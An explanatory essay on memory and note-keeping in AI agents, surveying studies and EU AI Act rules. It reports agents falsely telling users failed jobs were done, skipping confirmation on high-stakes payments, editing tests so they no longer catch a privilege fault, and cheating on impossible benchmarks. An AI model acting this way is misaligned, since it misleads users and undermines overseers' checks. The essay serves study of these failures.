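In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested whether an agent applies a correction to a different case. In each of 71 scenarios, their system first processes the record of an earlier session, in which a user might correct the agent's work on one company. The agent then gets a request about another company. The system turns corrections into short commands and inserts each one at the point in a job where it applies. It also writes commands from the agent's own failed tool calls.

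With this system, the agent complied 95% of the time with what it should have picked up, compared with 55% when a simpler program retrieved pieces of the old transcripts and 10% with no memory. In the ten scenarios where the lesson came from patterns in the agent's own tool use, the figures were 90%, 10% and 0%. The commands used about 159 tokens per request, while the pieces of transcript used about 1,705.

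GPT-4 judged the answers against a list of requirements, and a program checked the points it could settle mechanically. The same team built the system, the benchmark, the requirements and the adapted versions of two rival methods, so the results need independent replication. The score also measures how well the agent follows corrections, which is effective only if the corrections are right and still apply.

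### Equal scores until the tool changes

The manager's argument is harder to defend when two agents get the same score by different methods. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *Experience Rot* with three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar required the agent to list an event's invitees under "attendees", and the other required "guests".

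Some agents had already completed a similar task, and others were new to the service. When the documentation was complete and the service had not changed, the experienced agents always succeeded and the new ones succeeded in 88–100% of runs, depending on the kind of detail. A manager would have little reason to prefer either group based on those scores.

Then the researchers changed the service without announcing it. The experienced agents' success rate fell to 26–49%, while agents without experience did as well as before. An experienced agent typically wrote "attendees" again, even when it had been given the current tool definition, which listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the field it didn't recognise, and saved an event with nobody invited. In 347 of 348 such failures, the agent told the user that the job was done.

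New and experienced agents had been working differently all along. New agents searched the documentation first in every run when only the documentation gave the field names, and in 70% of runs when only the documentation explained what a number meant. Experienced agents searched it first in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. One experienced agent noticed that a field was no longer in the definition but used it anyway because "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

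Experience helped more clearly when the documentation was incomplete, for instance when it listed priorities from 1 to 4 without specifying which end was urgent. New agents then succeeded in 63% of runs, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with out-of-date experience in 23%.

In these runs, the experience was earlier in the same conversation. The researchers also tested stores that carried over to a new session, using tasks the agent could rarely do without its earlier experience. Out-of-date experience lowered performance by 20 to 30 percentage points in those tests, compared with 53 when it was in the conversation. So agents with notes do have this problem, but the largest figures don't apply to them. The services were also artificial, with one silent change at a time, whereas a real service would sometimes return an error that revealed the change.

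The migration agent could fail like this if somebody wrote a new script and left the old one in the project. The old script would still run and report no error, so the agent would have no obvious reason to look for another.

### Notes that are broader than the lesson

A note can cause harm even if the tools stay the same. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do routine chores such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

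Agents with these notes then attempted 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as paying out $1.2 million. Each task had a hidden problem that the agent would find by checking or that gave it a reason to ask the user first. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks.

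Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can apply an instruction too broadly. It may write a note that covers more than the user meant, such as "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions", or it may read an accurate record and apply it too widely. To illustrate the first, suppose that skipping confirmation is right only for routine clean-ups, which make up one in ten of the agent's later jobs. An agent that follows its note exactly will wrongly skip confirmation in nine jobs out of ten if the note omits this limit, and in none if the note includes it.

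A model rated 599 of the notes and judged 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. Agents that received the raw transcript instead of a note also acted unsafely, in 10–60% of runs, so writing notes more carefully wouldn't remove the whole problem. Having a supervisor read the notes carefully wouldn't either, because the ratings did not reliably predict which notes led to unsafe actions.

In another of their experiments, which is close to the web shop's work, agents repaired outdated software tests for code that was correct and locked. Changing the test was the right fix, and many agents wrote that procedure down. After ten such sessions, the researchers reversed the situation, so that the test was right and the locked code had a fault. In one case, the code gave an unknown user an administrator's rights.

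In 82.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5, working from its own notes, changed the test so that the test no longer caught the fault. It did this in 3.2% of runs without memory and in 0.8% with the original transcripts. During the first ten sessions, an agent that followed the rule "change the test" would have scored as well as one that checked whether the test or the code was wrong.

These effects varied widely between models. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating, memories of legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Most of the models came from Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, and the team designed the high-stakes tasks to bring out harmful behaviour. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

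Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried attaching a one-sentence reason to each command in their system. Compliance stayed level or fell slightly, because the model sometimes overrode the command after considering the reason, which their benchmark counts as a failure. In the payment task, an agent that thought about why the user had once waived confirmation might have done better, though nobody tested this.

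### Lessons that get worse as the agent revises them

Many systems rewrite their lessons as new experience comes in. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves the lessons. They took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to write lessons from. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle. But when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only about half by the tenth round.

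The fall from 100% somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles on which the model had already done well. They also ran a larger set of 33 solvable puzzles ten times, and the model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of revision, and 38.5% after ten. Bad experience can't explain this substantial loss, since the solutions the model worked from were correct.

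The percentage of puzzles solved, shown in the table, rose and then fell when a coding agent had full control of its notes, including the freedom to delete them.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Each fall may be partly due to chance, because the best of several measurements is usually a lucky one. Still, a company that tested GLM at its best point would have reported that notes doubled the model's success, but the whole gain had disappeared by step 400.

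Zhang and colleagues then changed the revision process one part at a time. With ordinary rewriting, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of the puzzles. If it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, it solved 64.0%. If it could only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones, it solved 70.0%. With the raw records and no lessons, it solved 76.6%. Editing old lessons caused much of the drop, and letting them influence new ones caused a further drop, but the model had already lost some information when it first condensed a record.

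A wrong lesson may also come back after someone deletes it. Suppose the web shop's agent decides that it must empty the database before every test run. A programmer removes the rule, but the agent's memory still holds twenty transcripts in which it emptied the database and the tests then passed. The agent could easily write the same rule again from these transcripts. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this "error reproduction" and tests a design meant to limit it. In this design, the agent keeps its raw records, writes guidance for a task when it needs some, and discards the guidance afterwards.

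In four comparisons, discarding guidance gave better results than storing it, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Scout in the simulated household, which scored 54.7% with temporary guidance and 26.7% with stored guidance. These results don't establish that reproduced errors caused the difference. Guidance written for the present task may simply fit it better than guidance written for an old one, and the direct evidence for the loop consists of correlations between earlier and later lessons. Storing lessons still helped on average. Across nine combinations of model and task, a plain agent with no store averaged about 41%, agents with stored lessons 49.0%, those with raw records 53.5%, and those with temporary guidance 59.9%.

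### Are these failures just poor effectiveness?

The manager can accept all of this and keep her argument, because all these research teams found the harm by measuring behaviour. An agent that saves an event without its guests is ineffective, and anyone who called it effective had tested too few cases. She will say that she needs more tests but still doesn't need the word "learning".

She can even work out when stored experience is worth the risk. With incomplete documentation, the calendar agents succeeded in 100% of runs with valid experience, 23% with out-of-date experience and 63% with none. Let *q* be the share of future jobs that come after an unnoticed change. Experience and no experience then do equally well when:

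$$100(1-q) + 23q = 63$$

This gives *q* = 37/77, or about 48%, so experience is better on average unless nearly half of the jobs come after an unnoticed change. With complete documentation, the threshold is much lower. If new agents succeed 95% of the time and agents with out-of-date experience 40%, both within the ranges that Xu, Yin and colleagues reported, experience is worse on average once *q* passes 5/60, or about 8%.

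The sum is useful, but the manager can't work out *q* by watching the agent, because *q* depends on how often other people change their software. The sum also gives every failure the same weight, although one unchecked payment of $1.2 million could cost more than a thousand good sessions save.

A deeper problem with her plan to run more tests is that they can't cover every way future jobs might differ from past ones. If the agent does 300 randomly chosen jobs from the shop's usual work without failing, she can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such jobs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if the experienced calendar agents had passed 300 tests before the change, she would have learned nothing about how they would do the day after.

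To choose among them, she needs some idea of how the agent works. Previous research had found that agents tend to repeat what they did in similar stored cases. Xu, Yin and colleagues renamed a field because they suspected that agents copy their earlier calls. Someone who thought the agent had come to understand the calendar would have had less reason to try this. Liang and colleagues looked for tasks outside the situation the notes came from because they expected notes to lose the conditions under which they apply. Zhang and colleagues continued for 400 steps because they expected small losses to add up.

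A wrong idea of the mechanism can also produce a misleading test. Researchers often write an agent's past experience for it instead of having it do the earlier task itself. Xu, Yin and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent checked its result after saving an event. Agents given this out-of-date history succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents whose out-of-date experience came from doing the earlier task themselves. The agents given the written history had copied its check along with its old field name. A tester who used that history would have found only about a fifth of the drop in success that out-of-date experience really causes.

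The manager could also reply that searching the documentation is behaviour too, and that she could have recorded it before the calendar changed. That's true, and the record would have warned her. But her argument then depends on much more than success rates. She has to record the steps an agent takes, change its surroundings on purpose, and estimate what it would do in cases she hasn't tried, as Peirce did with his diamond. She needs at least a rough theory of the agent to decide which steps and changes matter.

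An account of how an agent produces its results doesn't need the word "learning". The experienced calendar agent had learned by the functional definition, but nobody could have predicted from this that it would stop checking. "Pattern matching" is no better unless the speaker says which patterns. "It repeats its last successful call without checking" is more useful to a tester, because she can work out from it what to change in the next test. She is right that the label adds little, but wrong to think that scores on past work can replace an account of how the agent produced them.

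### Whether trained weights fail in the same ways

Training doesn't generally prevent these failures either, so they don't count against documents in particular. Models that write code often call functions that newer versions of the software have withdrawn, because those functions were in their training text. Similarly, in the calendar experiments, new agents with incomplete documentation had to rely on habits from training. They succeeded every time when the service numbered January as month 1, but only 40% of the time when it numbered January as month 0.

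Trained systems also generalise too widely. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. During training, going for the coin and just running right would have earned the same score. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code.

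Errors can also compound in training. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models deteriorate when each generation trains on text produced by the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original data and adding the new text to it can prevent this, which is similar to keeping raw records alongside an agent's lessons.

The decline under constant revision most resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues think their result is different, because the puzzles stayed the same and the lessons became distorted rather than fading. But training can also go wrong on a fixed task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is one engineer's account of training on a small budget, but a manager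 who watches a single number could be misled in the same way.

None of these studies put the same experience into both a store and a set of weights and then changed the conditions for both. *Continual-ARC* came closest, but its rules never changed. A direct comparison could use the calendar. One agent would keep notes on how to schedule events, a copy would train on the same sessions, and the researchers would then rename the field. The trained copy might check the current definition more often, because its input would contain no old call to repeat. It might equally keep using the old field name despite the new definition, because training had fixed that name so firmly in its weights.

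## Decisions that depend on the classification

The manager also has to decide how to correct the agent, what to do when a new model comes out, and what to tell the agent's users. For most of these decisions, she can ignore the word "learning" if she knows where the agent keeps what it has gained. The word matters more in law and in public descriptions, because lawmakers and companies already use it there.

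### Removing a behaviour

If the migration rule is wrong, a programmer can delete the line, and the next session starts without it. If the rule had been trained into the model's weights instead, there would be no line to delete. The builder could restore a saved copy of the old weights, but the model would then lose everything else it had gained since.

Deleting the line may not be enough either, because an agent that has followed a rule for months may have written other notes because of it, and those notes stay. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, looked for such leftovers in an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent had a file that described its character as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent, then repeatedly asked for quick answers while the agent saved notes. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but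 kept the notes.

A second model, GPT-4.1, rated the agent's answers to five tasks, such as deciding what to do about a suspicious payment. The table gives its average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

| Self-description | Saved notes | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | From the requests for quick answers | 7.0 |
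| Original, restored | The same notes | 5.4 |

Tallam divides the change that remained by the original change:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

About two thirds of the shift survived, although anyone who read the self-description would have thought that the agent was back to normal.

The notes may have contained an instruction to be quick, since one of the requests asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to this team than completeness in a first response. An agent that still answers quickly after reading such a note is doing what its users asked. Tallam also didn't make the same requests under the original description. If the agent had scored 5.4 there too, the temporary change of description would have contributed nothing. The rating model saw the current self-description, so it wasn't blind to the condition.

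A second trial avoided the requests for speed by giving GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 notes made up of fifty short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the test tasks. Tallam compared embeddings to measure how far each answer had moved from the original agent's, and the ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But almost any extra text might move an answer that far, and Tallam accepts that the trial can't separate this from a lasting effect of the changed description. With GPT-4o mini, the restored agent was about as far from the original (0.149) as an agent with the decisive description and no notes (0.153).

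Neither trial also cleared the notes. Tallam points out that clearing them would give the model exactly the same input as at the start. A frozen model would then behave as it did before, apart from random variation. This is an advantage of storing changes in documents, whether or not we call those changes learning.

Clearing everything also destroys the useful notes. It is better to record which older notes the agent had in its input when it wrote each new one. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the team can then review everything the agent wrote under its influence. Cloos and colleagues had to erase every mention of the rock technique before they could see what their agent did without it. The team must also check outside the store, since deleting a note doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to the code.

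### Replacing the model

When a better model comes out, the web shop can give it the old project file. If the agent's lessons were in trained weights, the shop would generally have to train the new model too, so it would need the records it used to train the old one.

The new model may respond differently to the same documents, though. Tallam's second trial gives some evidence of this. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku received the same fifty notes, and GPT-4o mini shortened its answers much more. With the original self-description and no notes, GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters and Claude Haiku's averaged 1,726. With the notes added, the averages fell to 575 (64% shorter) and 1,143 (34% shorter). None of the notes asked for short answers, so the models probably picked up the style from the short answers in the notes.

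A difference like this could matter for the migration rule. One model might run the script once at the start of a session, while another runs it before every test. A third might check the database and skip the script as unnecessary. The team should therefore retest the project file after changing the model, even if nobody has edited the file.

Some lines will also have lost their purpose. If the agent wrote "check that every file you mention exists" because the old model often invented file names, the line is useless for a model that doesn't. Whoever maintains the file can't tell this from the line alone.

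### Keeping the documents in order

People can read a project file but not a model's weights. They still have to decide which lines to keep, and Chakrabarti found that they rarely remove lines one at a time. Of the instructions removed from project files in the study, 67.2% went in mass rewrites, in which a single update removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first mass rewrite, the median file shrank by 73.1%. It then grew by 4.8% with each update, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

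Apart from mass rewrites, an instruction's chance of deletion halves about every three updates. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never go at all. The expected length of a file that nobody rewrites is then roughly:

$$\text{length} \approx A \times S \times t$$

Here *A* is the number of instructions added per update, *S* is the share that nobody ever deletes, and *t* is the number of updates. If the web shop's file gains four lines per update, it will hold about 4 × 0.745 × 100 = 298 lines after a hundred updates.

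Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a line is there and are afraid to remove it. People delete old lines less often than new ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were deleting lines that were out of date. They also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. These are only correlations, but they fit the explanation well.

Testing deletions doesn't solve the problem, because instructions can overlap. Suppose one instruction is to run the migration script and another is to rebuild the database from the newest files. The tests pass if the team removes either one, but fail if it removes both. To check every combination in a file of 39 instructions, the median length, the team would have to test 2³⁹ versions, or about 550 billion. Someone who knows why an instruction is there can often decide at once whether to keep it.

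Chakrabarti therefore tested what happens when reasons are recorded as comments. A model built up a list of instructions for a writing task, using reports of which hidden requirements the results had failed. It could attach a comment to each instruction and see the comments when it next revised the list, but the model that did the writing never saw them. After 51 rounds, lists without comments were 211.3% longer than the reference list, while lists with comments were only 1.4% longer.

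Both kinds of list met 44.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the reference list and 22.2% with no instructions. So the comments kept the lists short but didn't help them meet more requirements. In a related trial, comments from unrelated tasks produced lists that were just as short but met fewer requirements, so a short list isn't a sign of good maintenance.

A smaller test used files from 11 real repositories, with comments that a model had reconstructed from each project's history. When a model pruned files that included these comments, the pruned files met 44.2% of the requirements, compared with 37.6% for files pruned without comments and 42.1% for the unpruned files. Chakrabarti ran this test only once, and the gain over the unpruned files is small.

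For the migration rule, a useful comment would be "added after thirty tests failed because the discount column was missing; remove if the tests start to build their own database". Chakrabarti's design shows comments only to whoever maintains the file. It therefore prevents an agent from using the reason to override the rule, as Vahdat and Vaezipoor's agent sometimes did, but also from using it to recognise an exception.

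Since anyone who can write to the store can influence later sessions, a company should protect it as carefully as its code.

### The EU's rules on systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". This definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change in use, so the same input may lead to a different result. Because of the word "may", a system doesn't need this ability to count as an AI system, so the web shop's agent can fall under the definition whether or not it learns.

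Learning matters more for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The coding agent is probably not one of them, but software that filters job applications generally is. For example, a recruitment agency might use an agent with a frozen model that keeps notes on how recruiters treated earlier applicants.

Two of the Act's provisions set special rules for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into use. One, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, the recruitment agent might note after a few rejections that recruiters dislike career gaps. It would then rank applicants with gaps lower, recruiters would choose fewer of them, and the agent's next notes would confirm the first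 one.

The other provision, on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, covers the assessment of whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

*Article 15* applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) also amended Article 43. The Commission's page does not yet include the amendments, so a provider should check the new text before relying on the rule about changes determined in advance.

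The Act doesn't define "continues to learn", so it isn't certain that the phrase covers the recruitment agent. The guidelines on adaptiveness are the closest help, and they support including it. They describe a change in a system's behaviour, and they count storage and instructions among the system's parts. The agent may rank the same application differently in December than in January because of its notes.

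A provider could object that the input was not the same, because the model's real input includes the notes. This is the earlier disagreement about the model and the whole system, now as a legal question. The provider could also argue that the term "self-learning" in the guidelines would hardly cover a line that a programmer typed.

The first objection is weak because the Act regulates AI systems here, and the notes are part of the system that the agency uses. The feedback-loop rule also fits a store of notes well, since a saved note is an output that becomes a later input. It would be odd if the rule covered a system that develops a bias through its weights but not one that develops the same bias through its notes. An agent that writes its own notes therefore probably "continues to learn" in the sense of these provisions. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice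 of the European Union can settle the question.

This classification would place the provider under the duty about feedback loops, but the provider could also benefit from the special rule about planned changes. That benefit may be small, because the Act elsewhere defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. It is also unclear how precisely a provider can plan the notes of an agent that decides for itself what to save. An assessor would learn almost nothing from "The agent will learn from experience", but could check a limit such as "The agent may save the format in which a recruiter wants summaries, but nothing about which applicants succeeded".

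### The case against calling retrieval learning in law

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that official texts often confuse retrieval with learning. They reviewed eleven regulatory texts and frameworks on AI agents. Their main example is guidance from the New South Wales government, which describes agents as adapting continuously through learning and using memory to improve over time. They find the same mistake in New Zealand's guidance for businesses and in publicity from the Bank of Singapore.

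In their view, an agent with a frozen model doesn't learn when a program adds old text to its input. They warn that a law that treats this as learning might require a new certificate or impact assessment because an agent has supposedly evolved, when "in reality the system has not changed at all". Regulators might also overlook what the developer chose to store, what the program retrieves, and the model's instructions for using it.

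The warning about overlooked choices is useful. Someone inspecting the recruitment agent should ask who decided to let it save notes about rejected applicants, but might not think to ask if the law mentions only "learning".

But Osmond and Jego's claim that the system hasn't changed is wrong for an agent that writes its own notes. The system now ranks some applicants differently, even though the model hasn't changed. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticise the G7 countries for treating an agent's powers as a property of the model, when those powers come from the model, loop and tools together. By the same reasoning, they should consider all of these parts when judging whether the system has changed. Their proposed definition of an agent also includes "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback", which an agent with a frozen model can do only through something outside the weights.

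They also say that retrieval isn't learning in any machine-learning sense, but it can count as learning under both Mitchell's definition and Samuel's use of the word. Lawmakers could adopt the narrower sense that many engineers use, but they don't have to.

### Regulating by effect

Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by asking how much a system's behaviour has changed since its approval, regardless of where it stores the change. An applicant who loses a job to a bad rule suffers the same harm whether the rule is in a text file or in the model's weights. To comply, the recruitment agency would keep a fixed set of test applications, run the agent on them at intervals, and seek a new assessment if the agent's decisions had changed by more than an agreed amount.

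The agency has to compare each updated agent with the version it approved. Suppose the limit is 2% of decisions, and each of ten updates to the notes changes 1.5% of them. Every update passes if the agency compares it only with the previous version. But if each update changes different decisions, the December agent decides 15% of cases differently from the one approved in January. Tallam recommends monitoring of this kind, with alerts for changes that add up over time. A company whose January approval rested only on the model being frozen has no such comparison, so the approval is little evidence of how its agent decides cases in December.

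*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) gives another reason to repeat the tests. Herd argues that an agent that saves its conclusions may come to act on different aims from those its developers trained into the model, even if the model stays the same. When he wrote this, he knew of no agent that directed its own memory in the way he had in mind. Liang and colleagues have since found that agents' own notes can make them skip safety checks, a narrower change of the kind he expected.

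Testing by effect has drawbacks that a rule about weights avoids. Anyone can check whether the weights have changed without running a test, but an agent's decisions vary between runs even with identical notes, so the agency would have to run the January version several times to find out how much variation is normal. A fixed set of tests can also miss a harmful habit, as happened with the calendar agents, which scored perfectly until the calendar changed. A sensible law would probably require both repeated tests and a record of every change to the store, so that an inspector can look for problems the tests don't cover.

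### What to tell users

When a company says that its assistant "learns from you", customers may reasonably expect to correct a mistake only once and to have the assistant apply the correction to similar cases. If the assistant saves corrections as notes, the first expectation depends on whether it retrieves the right note, and the second on how the model interprets it. Customers may also think that their conversations change the model everyone else uses. Notes kept for one customer don't do that, although a company might separately train future models on the same conversations, and should say so if it does.

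In a 2025 discussion under Herd's post, one user wrote that ChatGPT had come to seem more intelligent and "human" as its memory file filled up, and that it appeared to share his values. He compared the effect to fine-tuning (further training of the weights). Another commenter, the writer Gwern, noted that ChatGPT's recall of other sessions was all or nothing. He concluded that it was retrieving text, because he would have expected vaguer recall if its weights had changed. These are only two people's impressions, and the product may work differently now. But someone who thinks the assistant has absorbed his values may trust it with decisions that its notes don't cover.

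Osmond and Jego think officials use human terms partly because they have no other vocabulary. In this case, plain alternatives exist. The web shop could tell its staff: "The agent saves notes about this project and reads them in later sessions. It may miss a note or misapply it. You can read, correct and delete the notes." Staff who read this know where to look when the agent repeats a mistake. "It learns" isn't false by most of the definitions considered earlier, but it leaves out this information, which users need most.

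### Who answers for a rule that the agent wrote

Suppose the agent's line doesn't say that the migration script is only for the test database, and in a later session the agent runs the script on the live database and damages customers' orders. If a programmer had typed the line, the shop would ask her why she left that out. The agent can't be fined or dismissed, so somebody else has to answer for it.

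The AI Act divides most duties between a provider, who develops a system, and a deployer, who uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that this division doesn't fit agents. In their example, a company puts someone else's model in a loop and gives it access to a live database. The company has only "deployed" the model, but it has created the agent's ability to do damage. They think the Act is unclear about who is then liable. Compensation for damage also depends on other laws and on contracts, so the Act's categories alone wouldn't settle the shop's case.

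A fair first question is who could have prevented the damage. The maker of the agent program chose to let the agent save rules without checking them. The shop chose to let the agent edit the project file and reach the live database. A programmer may have approved the new line without thinking about where else it might apply. Each had some control, and their shares of responsibility don't depend on whether the agent learned the rule or only stored it. A company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by saying that the agent learned the rule on its own or that the model was frozen.

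People can't divide responsibility fairly unless they know where a line came from, so the shop should record who or what wrote each line, in which session, and who approved it. It could also require a person to approve every line the agent writes. But that person may stop reading carefully if the file grows as fast as those in Chakrabarti's study, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that even a careful reader would miss some dangerous notes. Denying the agent access to the live database is safer, because a bad line then can't damage the orders even if everyone misses it.
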